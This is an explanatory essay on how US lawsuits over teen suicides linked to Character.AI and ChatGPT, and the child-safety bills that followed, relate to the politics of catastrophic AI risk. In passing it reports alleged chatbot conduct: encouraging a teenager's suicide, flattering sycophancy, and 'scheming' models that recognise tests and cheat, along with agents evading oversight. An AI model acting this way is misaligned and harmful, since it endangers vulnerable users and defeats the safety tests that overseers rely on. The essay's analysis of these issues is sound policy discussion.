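# Should AI safety advocates build on companion-chatbot harms or treat them as a diversion?

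## What are the Garcia and Raine cases, and why do AI safety advocates disagree about them?

A companion chatbot is one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Since 2024, parents in the United States have sued AI companies over the deaths of teenagers who had long conversations with chatbots. The two best-known suits are *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother filed in October 2024, and *Raine v. OpenAI*, which two California parents filed in August 2025. Partly because of these suits, child safety has become one of the strongest political pressures on the AI industry.

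The suits also started an argument among AI safety advocates, the people and groups mainly concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass harm, for instance if AI helps someone build a biological weapon or humans lose control of it. Some advocates want to use public anger about companion chatbots to win wider regulation of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Others expect the chatbot cases to draw attention away from catastrophic risk, or fear that politicians will offer action on one problem in exchange for inaction on the other. Child-safety groups, which campaign to protect minors online, are separate from AI safety advocates and may not share either view.

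### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk with chatbots, many of them made by other users. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. Megan Garcia sued the company, both founders, Google and Google's parent Alphabet after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024.

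No trial tested Garcia's account. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) sets it out in detail, but a judge must assume a plaintiff's allegations are true when deciding whether a suit may go ahead. Garcia alleges that Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and these exchanges became romantic and sexual. He also talked with a Character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn, quit his basketball team and did worse at school. A human therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but, unaware of the app, attributed his problems to social media. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. Days later he found it and wrote to a Character that he could "come home" to it right away. The chatbot's reply urged him to, and he died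 soon afterwards.

Garcia's case rests largely on the app's design. She alleges that the company built Characters to pass for people, did not confirm users' ages, and failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about. She also sued Google because it had supplied specialized computing services and later rehired the company's founders under a $2.7 billion licensing deal. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbots' output because users have a right to receive it, and that product liability law does not apply because the app is a service. Google also argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

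In January 2026 the two companies agreed "in principle" to settle this and several similar suits, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The Tech Justice Law Project, a litigation group on the plaintiffs' side, still listed the case as active in February, before the 90 days were up. By October, Harrison Dupré (2026) described it as settled in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Character.AI had filed for Chapter 11, which lets a company in financial trouble reorganize or sell itself under a US court's supervision. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds",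 but it had also struggled for revenue, so the lawsuits are at most part of the explanation.

### What the May 2025 ruling decided

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway denied most of the defendants' request to dismiss Garcia. Her ruling is the closest thing to a legal precedent that the case produced. She did not decide that chatbot output is not speech, although news reports often reduced the ruling to that claim.

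On speech, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive information. The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and it argued mostly by analogy, comparing Characters to figures in video games and to people on social media. Conway replied that the court had to consider how a new medium resembles protected ones, and that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI system. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, but the company could still argue the point again with more evidence.

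Conway held that the app was a product only for claims about how the company built it, such as the lack of age checks or of a way to report trouble, or the Characters' human mannerisms. A claim that a Character said something harmful would fail as a product liability claim, because courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control.

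Google also stayed in the case, on the theory that it had knowingly helped Character.AI. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and, at Garcia's request, dropped Alphabet from the case. A Character.AI spokesperson told the *Florida Record*, in an email that Legal Newsline quoted, that the court had simply not been ready to rule on all of the company's arguments.

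All this comes from one trial judge at an early stage, and other courts need not follow it. The parties settled before any jury or appeals court could consider the questions further, which is why Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, predicted that litigation would continue for a long time.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. On August 26 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods, and dissuaded him from telling his parents how he felt. They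 also allege that OpenAI could already block conversations and did so when users requested copyrighted material, but chose not to when users talked about self-harm.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The company told the court in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), adds that the Raines quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. Both sides may be describing the same transcripts accurately, because a chatbot can refer a user to a helpline many times over several months and still do harm in other messages. No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT did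 such harm here, or whether that harm caused the death.

The Raine case is still open. At the end of January 2026 a judge ordered the coordination of 13 suits over ChatGPT and mental health, including Raine, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). One judge now handles the steps before trial for all of them. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that by July there were about two dozen suits, that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last years. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No trial date appears to have been set.

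States have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight later complaints share long identical passages and center on the charge that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. Many of the allegations, which remain unproven, concern children, data collection and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when that harms the user. But the states also accuse OpenAI of testing its models too little before release, breaking a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and exposing the public to "rogue" agents that act against their users' intentions. Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. AI safety advocates have raised these latter concerns for years,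 and the states now raise them in the same complaints as the harms to children.

### A companion app and a frontier model

The choice of defendant matters more to the disagreement among AI safety advocates than any detail of the pleadings. Character.AI is a companion service that its makers sold as entertainment. A legislature could bar minors from it without affecting how anyone trains or tests the most powerful models. Garcia also involved Google, a frontier developer, but only indirectly, as a supplier and business partner.

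Raine directly names a frontier developer, OpenAI, over its main product, ChatGPT. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* contrasted the two cases early, arguing that Raine points to problems across the whole industry because OpenAI markets ChatGPT for general purposes. The Center is an advocacy group and wants that reading to prevail, but the cases do differ in practice. People use ChatGPT for homework and programming, and some use it for comfort, so a court or legislature that orders changes to its behavior is acting on a company that AI safety advocates were already trying to regulate.

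AI safety advocates were instead seeking laws to prevent catastrophic harm. In September 2024, less than a month before Garcia sued, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against such harm. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, later introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued.

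SB 53 is a transparency law. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce specified risks, but it doesn't prescribe their methods. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The death of one teenager after months of conversation with a chatbot is far below that threshold. California addressed companion chatbots in a separate law the same autumn. In December, New York enacted the RAISE Act, the second state law on frontier models.

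Congress could preempt such laws by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 it considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for several years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### An older quarrel, turned around

Some people worried about extinction from AI now fear that attention to chatbot harms will distract from that risk. Before either lawsuit, critics made the opposite complaint. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers who studied discrimination, surveillance and labor conditions objected that such talk drew attention from harms already under way, and the journal *Nature* made the same case in an editorial that June.

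Some people tried to reconcile the two camps. In the post *We are fighting a shared battle* (2023), Gideon Futerman called on them to campaign together. It appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement that carries much writing on catastrophic risk. Futerman wrote it before teenagers' use of chatbots became a political issue, so the post is a precedent for the alliance now under discussion but not evidence of how that alliance would turn out.

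The early record of advocates' reactions to Garcia is thin. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose weekly newsletter many AI safety advocates read, gave the suit a section of one issue in October 2024, but the case produced no sustained debate about strategy. SB 1047 had just been vetoed, and a role-playing app probably seemed to have little to do with governing frontier models. Raine came when preemption was already a threat, and it drew more writing, including an essay by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Most of the positions date from 2025, so advocates were not split over these cases from the start.

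### Two positions and three disputes

Advocates who want to build on the cases argue that in each one, a company under commercial pressure released a system whose behavior it could not reliably control, ignored warnings, and left the public to discover the dangers. They think a catastrophe would come about the same way, and that these cases show it on a scale that parents, juries and senators can grasp. In this view, AI safety advocates spent years describing dangers that few voters had seen, and would be foolish to stand aside when the same companies have to answer for real deaths.

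Advocates who see the cases as a diversion argue that remedies such as age checks, parental controls and crisis hotlines do nothing about a model that can help design a pathogen or evade its overseers. Legislators have limited time and may feel that they have dealt with AI once they have protected children. Worse, child safety is easy to separate from the rest of AI policy. A bill that preempts state AI laws can exempt those on child safety, and so win over the most popular opponents of preemption while still overriding laws like SB 53.

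People who disagree about these cases are usually having three disputes at once. One is about whether the duties that protect a teenager from a chatbot would also restrain a developer whose model could cause mass harm. Age checks plainly would not, but testing before release or liability for careless design might, depending on the text of the particular bill.

A parent who reads about Adam Raine may come to distrust AI companies in general, or may see AI, like social media, as a screen-time problem. Surveys and experiments can test which reaction is more common.

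Advocates can also disagree about how bargaining would go in an alliance with child-safety groups. These groups can bring votes that AI safety advocates lack, but they can also accept an offer that gives them what they want and leaves their partners with nothing. An advocate could believe the two problems need quite different rules and still want the alliance because it helps block preemption. Another could expect to lose in the final deal even while thinking the rules overlap a good deal.

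## Would rules that protect children also reduce catastrophic risk?

People who expect rules that protect children to also reduce catastrophic risk usually argue that the two problems share a cause. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. A study in *Science* found that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report from a technology think tank that opposes many proposed restrictions on chatbots. A developer can therefore train a model that flatters a suicidal teenager without intending to. AI safety advocates worry about the same gap between what training rewards and what the developer wants in models that could do far more damage.

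Even if they are right about the cause, the remedies may differ. A law can change how a company trains and tests its models, or only who may use the finished product and what happens when a conversation goes wrong.

### Ball's reading of Raine

Within days of the Raines' suit, Dean Ball argued that it had exposed a blind spot, which he also saw in his own writing. In *For All Issues So Triable*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he pointed out that the EU's AI Act, Colorado's SB 205, and California's SB 1047 and SB 53 never mention sycophancy. He wrote that researchers had better methods for measuring and reducing the risk that a model helps build a bioweapon than for deciding how a chatbot should treat a troubled teenager, and that almost none of the money spent on AI safety nonprofits had gone to the problems in Raine.

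Legislators have since begun to mention sycophancy in their bills. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed S 9051, which bars companion chatbots for minors and allows fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill lists outputs that prioritize flattery or sycophancy among its unsafe features. California's proposed SB 1119 would stop platforms from giving "excessively sycophantic" responses, according to ITIF, which disapproves of the provision. Both are child-safety bills, so concern about children has drawn legislators' attention to a fault in AI models that the frontier bills had overlooked.

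A reader commented under Ball's essay that people can care about both bioweapons and self-harm, and doubted that work on bioweapons explained the neglect of self-harm. This seems right, because Ball showed a gap but not what caused it. OpenAI could have paid for research on both, which is what the reader wanted AI companies to do.

Ball also thought Raine raised the main question of alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), which is when a model should do what its user asks, when it should refuse, and who decides. A chatbot that discusses suicide methods with a teenager and one that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous have both failed to refuse. The parallel applies better to misuse than to loss of control, where a model acts on its own and there may be no request to refuse.

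He also asked what would happen when someone repeated the facts of Raine on a freely available model running on a home computer, where no developer can monitor the conversation. Another reader reported a similar case. In tests for a contest, gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, had encouraged a user who hinted at suicide. That is one person's account, but rules for companies that operate chatbots do not cover a model run this way, whether the danger is to its user or to thousands of other people.

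### Can lawsuits prevent a catastrophe?

Ball argued that regulators and think tanks guess at future harms and often guess wrong, while courts deal with harms that have happened. He compared lawsuits to OpenAI's practice of releasing gradually stronger models so that society can learn from experience. He thought a workable system of AI governance would emerge partly from cases like Raine, but he also wanted Congress or the states to give judges a common framework, and experts to define what care a developer owes to children and people in distress.

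Discovery in a lawsuit comes after the injury, which is too late for catastrophic risks. A society can learn from a lawsuit over one death and prevent the next, but an engineered pandemic would do too much harm before anyone could learn from it.

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that tort law, under which people sue over injuries, also aims to deter harm. In a negligence case, a court weighs how foreseeable the risk was, how severe the harm could be, and how burdensome the safeguards would have been. A company that expects to face this test has a reason to guard against an accident that has never happened.

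The incentive weakens as the accident gets larger, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500 million, so it has a financial reason to spend about a tenth of what the precautions are worth to everyone else. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It would also be harder to prove that the model caused the harm. In Raine, the chat logs record what the model wrote to the person who died. In a biological attack, a terrorist would have carried out the killing, and the company could argue that the terrorist would have found the information elsewhere.

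Liability might still help indirectly. If a jury punished a company for rushing a model through testing, the company would have a reason to test later models more carefully, perhaps for other dangers too. The court orders the Raines requested would help less. Ball lists eight, including age verification, parental controls, warnings, and refusals that users cannot get around. Only the eighth, quarterly audits by an independent monitor, resembles something AI safety advocates have sought, and the monitor would presumably check compliance with the other seven.

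### Leicht's case against narrow rules

The policy writer Anton Leicht also responded to the Raine suit in *AI & Child Safety* (2025), but he focused more on legislation. He expected legislators and AI companies to settle on child-specific fixes, such as age gates and special modes for minors, and thought this would be a mistake for both.

He began with the ways children get around age checks. They lie about their age, open new accounts, or talk their parents into giving them an adult account. When Louisiana restricted pornography, traffic moved from the sites that complied to less responsible ones, and after Britain's Online Safety Act took effect, downloads of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, rose sharply. Teenagers shut out of ChatGPT might move to cruder chatbots with fewer safeguards. Checks strict enough to prevent all this would intrude on everyone's privacy.

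Leicht thought that an age gate that children can get around can be worse than none, because it shifts blame away from the company. Once a company has complied with the law, it can respond to any new death by saying that the system worked and that the child, the parents or the school got around it. He thought this was a major reason companies would support such rules.

Leicht also argued that a narrow law would use up a political opportunity. Parties had not yet fixed their positions on AI, and the deaths had given the subject rare urgency. He wanted legislators to take up the larger question of how increasingly persuasive systems should treat the people who depend on them. If a law removed the most shocking cases from view, he thought, voters would stop noticing the wider problem even though it remained.

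He overstates the claim about evasion ("exist everywhere and really work nowhere"). An age check that some teenagers evade may still stop others. ITIF, which opposes mandatory checks, cites a 99.3 percent success rate for one age-estimation service with 13- to 17-year-olds, though that figure doesn't cover borrowed accounts. The prediction about companies has held up better. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

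Evidence that the opportunity has gone is harder to find. California enacted SB 53 and its companion-chatbot law within weeks of each other. A year later, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. But the draft would also override state AI laws.

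Leicht's alternative would not necessarily address catastrophic risk either. He wanted government to set safety goals and license private bodies to hold developers to them, but he recommended this mainly for near-term harms and admitted that he did not know what the final policy should be. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On AI and Children* (2026) criticizes people who treat child safety as an entry point for a broader war on AI.

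### Regulating the harm or the process

In November 2025, Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* made a more hopeful case, based on interviews with both camps. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, was glad that legislators took child safety seriously but worried about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways." He would prefer federal transparency and auditing requirements for frontier developers, with risks to children as one of several subjects.

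Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's online lives at the London School of Economics, favored regulating the process that produces harms over regulating the harms themselves, because safe design can also guard against dangers nobody has thought of yet. She added that adults are just as vulnerable to flattery and manipulation as children.

Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, wanted companies to test AI products before children use them, as manufacturers test car seats. He thought that if companies looked systematically for any harm a product could do, the benefits would extend beyond children. He did not see this as a replacement for age checks, which he called the "linchpin" of most regulation concerning minors.

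Weiss's argument depends on what the testers look for. A team that spends a month posing as lonely 14-year-olds will learn nothing about whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent. But a law that funds this child-safety testing may also create auditors, reporting channels and a habit of delaying release when results are bad, all of which would be useful when testing for dangers like nerve agents.

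### What the bills would do

**Age checks and bans for minors.** Senator Josh Hawley and colleagues introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. Both the original and amended versions, shown side by side in U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), would ban minors from using AI companions. The original would also have required everyone who used any AI chatbot to have an account and prove their age. The amended version would require this only of companion users, and it raises the maximum penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation.

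The amendments also moved the bill further from model development. The original made it an offense to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot while recklessly disregarding its promotion of suicide or violence. The new offense covers only making such a chatbot publicly available, and only when it urges minors to commit such acts. Another new clause bars the attorney general from writing rules on the development or general operation of AI systems outside the bill's own subjects, so officials could not use the act to regulate frontier AI generally. The bill would bind OpenAI as the seller of a chatbot, but would place no duty on a developer that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's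 office. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, is the main example of a law requiring crisis protocols. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) reproduces the text. Operators of companion chatbots in the state must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to a crisis line. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The definition covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", so it probably includes ChatGPT as well as apps like Character.AI.

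None of this addresses catastrophic risk, except that companies and the state will get some practice in reporting. An earlier version of the bill included third-party audits. Legislators replaced them with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result, according to a California Legislature analysis.

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, started out as the most ambitious of the child-safety bills. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it proposed a system modeled on the EU's AI Act, in which a new state board would sort AI products for children by risk. The bill would have banned companion chatbots for minors from 2028 and required developers of other high-risk products to assess them before and after release and undergo periodic independent audits. It also included incident reporting. These duties would have applied to model developers as well as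 the companies that ran the apps, and they would have created an auditing profession that a later law on catastrophic risk could have used.

The legislature removed nearly all of it. Common Sense Media's fact sheet *AB 1064* lists the audits, the risk assessment and the oversight board among the cuts, and puts the projected savings at several million dollars. The remaining text banned offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence, according to AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025). It is very hard to show that a general language model cannot produce a given kind of sentence. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors, and promised a new bill building on SB 243, as Axios' *California's next AI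 chatbots fight* (2025) reported. The legislature dropped its reconsideration of the veto in January 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025).

Two successor bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, revived risk assessments for companion chatbots, and in responding to them a child-safety group took up one of AI safety advocates' main concerns. In a letter to the bills' sponsors, *SB 1119 and AB 2023* (2026), the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed both as introduced, partly because they did not explicitly require companies to assess "scheming". The institute used the word for a model that recognizes a test and cheats on it, and cited research by OpenAI and Apollo Research that found such behavior in models from all the major frontier developers. A chatbot that behaves well only when tested could pass its assessment and then harm a child, and the same behavior would invalidate a test for dangerous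 capabilities. Scheming is the clearest overlap between child safety and catastrophic risk, because neither kind of test is very reliable until someone solves it.

SB 243 lets injured users sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This claim must be based on a breach of the law's chatbot rules, so it does not increase a developer's liability for a catastrophe. But the law also leaves operators' other legal duties in place, so complying with it doesn't make a company immune from a negligence suit. This partly answers Leicht's worry about blame, although the company's lawyers could still argue to the jury that the parents should have been watching.

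Transparency laws require AI developers themselves to publish safety plans, and a legislature can require those plans to cover risks to children as well. Utah tried this in 2026.

### Utah's HB 286

State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act in January 2026. He had consulted AI experts and child-safety groups, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. The bill largely followed SB 53 but required separate plans for catastrophic risk and child safety.

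Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), in the version that Fiefia proposed on January 28, applied mainly to large frontier developers, defined as companies that had used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. The child protection plan was required only of those that also ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. OpenAI would have had to write both plans. Character.AI, the defendant in Garcia, struggled for revenue and almost certainly would not have had to write either, even though the bill's supporters presented it as child protection.

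The two plans are similar in form, since each had to describe how the developer follows recognized standards, assesses and reduces the risk, uses outside assessors, updates the plan, responds to incidents and enforces all this internally. The catastrophic-risk plan also had to cover reviewing the risk before deciding to release a model, protecting the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft, and managing dangers from the company's own use of its models, including the danger that a model evades oversight. A child protection plan alone would have left out theft and loss of control, because these can do harm before any release, while a chatbot can't hurt children until they are allowed to use it.

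Developers would also have had to publish summaries of their assessments before releasing a model and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The bill protected whistleblowers and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It did not require an independent audit, because Fiefia said he had already removed that requirement, according to the Daily Herald's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*. Like SB 243 and AB 1064, the bill lost the provision most likely to serve both causes.

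In February the White House told Utah that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that it gave no legal justification. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* described this as the administration's first such intervention since President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, said the White House had taken something "potentially negotiable" and made it "existential". Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, called it "preposterous" for the federal government to tell the state to back off.

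Fiefia told Adam's story on the House floor and said the company had rushed out the chatbot to beat a competitor. UPR reported that the majority leader then moved to set the bill aside and that it never got a final vote. The bill died when the session ended on March 6. The Speaker said that he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the subject.

Fiefia's second bill that session covered only companion chatbots. The House passed it 68 to 1, but it failed in the Senate on March 5, according to the Better Utah Institute's *Companion Chatbot Safety Act*. The bill got further than HB 286, but leaving out catastrophic risk was not enough to make it law.

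## Does concern about children carry over to catastrophic risk or crowd it out?

Fiefia's Utah bill covered both children and catastrophic risk, but he told Adam Raine's story on the House floor. AI safety advocates disagree about whether voters moved by such a story will go on to worry about more powerful systems.

### The case for talking about superintelligence instead

Joseph Miller directs PauseAI UK, which wants to pause frontier AI development. In February 2026, in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* (2023), a running thread of short posts, he announced a joint protest with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with AI's present harms. He wrote that most people in AI safety favored broad coalitions in theory but had misgivings when they had to work with actual partners. Some replies on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety advocates write, fit this description.

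One commenter did not rule out coalitions but thought the main problem was communication. In the commenter's view, people need to understand that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, a system that could automate science and outmaneuver humans, and that nobody knows how to reliably control such a system's goals. Listeners tend to picture a better version of today's chatbots instead, as the commenter had seen even people at AI companies do. Talking about present harms without linking them to alignment therefore seemed "more of a distraction than a help."

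This argument depends on which policies are needed. The commenter would have felt differently if politically feasible policies could substantially reduce the risk and needed only a bigger coalition. But the commenter had in mind policies on the scale of forbidding private individuals to own more than eight GPUs (the chips that run and train AI models) or negotiating an international pause with China. Voters' dislike of companion chatbots will not persuade legislators to go that far. Advocates who would be satisfied with transparency laws like SB 53 need not accept the conclusion, since California and New York have passed such laws without most voters knowing what superintelligence is.

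The objection also applies only to harms unrelated to alignment, and Ball thought the sycophancy in the Raine case was related to it. A campaign could explain that connection, but one for age checks probably wouldn't.

Another commenter worried about "conflationary alliances", in which people unite behind a word that they use in different ways. A parent may take "AI safety" to mean that a chatbot won't discuss suicide methods with a child, while a researcher takes it to mean that humans stay in control of advanced AI. They can campaign together until a politician offers something called AI safety that satisfies only the parent. The commenter thought such alliances were already backfiring to some extent under the current administration, but didn't give an example. A separate forum comment similarly predicted that privacy campaigners who think extinction from AI is nonsense will ask for privacy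 rules rather than limits on computing power, and may oppose measures against a disaster they don't believe in.

The joint march in London on February 28 drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. PauseAI's own review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, called it "a great success of coalition building" and estimated that the two groups turned out in about equal numbers. Miller had kept PauseAI's sign-up page and demands separate from Pull the Plug's. Even so, one marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but is otherwise optimistic about AI, reported "mixed feelings" in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026). The march is only a mild test of the worry about alliances, because neither group had a bill to bargain over and Pull the Plug is not a child-safety group.

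### Greenblatt's suggestion

After the Senate removed the moratorium in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt posted a "quick take" urging people worried about catastrophic risk to consider working for organizations that had lobbied against the moratorium, including two child-safety groups, Fairplay and Common Sense Media. He thought AI work at Fairplay would be useful mostly for experience and connections, and noted that some groups on his list did not focus on catastrophic risk. He did not claim that concern about children would turn into concern about catastrophe.

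One commenter called most of the list promising but objected to child safety, arguing that "the vast majority of kids safety activism causes very large amounts of harm". The commenter thought that if these activists had helped oppose the moratorium, they had been right by accident.

A second commenter replied, conceding that some of Fairplay's demands, such as stopping schools from contacting children on social media, had nothing to do with the dangers the commenter feared. But the commenter said child-safety activists were "one of the only groups" to have won restrictions on AI capabilities that companies actually enforced. The commenter's evidence was that Google's Gemini 2.5 blocked more by default when generating images than when generating text, which the commenter credited to concern for children.

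The example does not fully support the claim. Companies have other reasons to be strict about images, including laws against sexual images of children and the embarrassment a fake picture of a celebrity could cause them. The restriction also filters a model's output without limiting its capabilities. But developers use similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons, so experience in getting companies to maintain them could be useful to AI safety advocates.

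### Is child safety a second cause?

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a broader argument for discipline. It compares AI safety advocates to an astronomer who finds an asteroid that may hit Earth but also posts about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will start to doubt her warning about the asteroid. The essay uses "load-bearing" for politics that a movement can't avoid, such as treaties and rules on computing power, and "hobby politics" for everything else.

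Its main example is climate change. Campaigners had a message that should have appealed to everyone, but the fossil fuel industry spent decades presenting the issue as a left-wing cause, and activists reinforced that impression by taking positions on many other issues. The essay therefore recommends that AI safety organizations and their public figures avoid publicly expressing opinions on other subjects, and that the movement seek supporters in both parties.

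Child safety does not fit neatly into either category. The essay's examples of hobby politics, such as housing and the Middle East, do not involve AI companies, whereas a law on chatbots may bind the same developers that AI safety advocates want to regulate. The advice to seek supporters in both parties also gives advocates a reason to engage with child safety. When a reader argued for an alliance with the left, the essay's author named Josh Hawley, the GUARD Act's sponsor, among the Republicans who seriously worry about AI. An AI safety advocate who wants Hawley's help will eventually have to talk about companion chatbots.

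### The case for a wider movement

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, made the opposite case. Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centers would bring people to protests, but extinction would not. He blamed all of these problems on a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody. He said that people's concern about these issues "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. McCoy also argued that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the groups that organize voters will shape what it does.

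John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction but thinks advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination." He wants them to approach people worried about their children, or about a data center near their home, and help them believe they can make a difference. Futerman had made the related argument in *We are fighting a shared battle* that present and future harms come largely from the same actors.

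Leicht rejected this strategy in the same article. He thought that a movement trying to address everyone's concerns would eventually drop extinction risk, and that causes that rally a crowd, including child safety, don't necessarily make good policy. He also thought a badly run popular movement could ruin AI safety advocates' two main assets, the credibility of their experts and the public's vague support for regulation. Sherman's career offers some support for this. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the labs shut down.

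Leicht admitted that he didn't know how to close the gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else. A commenter on Transformer's site argued that a purely left-wing movement also won't persuade a right-wing administration, but thought extinction could alarm the populist right if advocates presented it in terms of the right's own priorities. Child safety is less tied to the left than most of McCoy's causes, since Republicans sponsored both the GUARD Act and the Utah bill.

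Supporters of a wider movement can also point to Britain's Online Safety Act. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father campaigned over the harmful content that Instagram had shown her. Public discussion moved from harmful posts to the platform's design, and the resulting law gave a regulator powers that ministers have since extended, including to AI chatbots. A law inspired by harm to children can therefore grow, but this one has grown to cover more ways in which online services hurt their users and has not extended to biological weapons or loss of control.

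### What the polls show

Transformer cited a poll in which 90 percent of respondents supported action on AI's effects on minors. We can infer little from that about which law people want, how much they would give up for it, or what they think about other dangers from AI.

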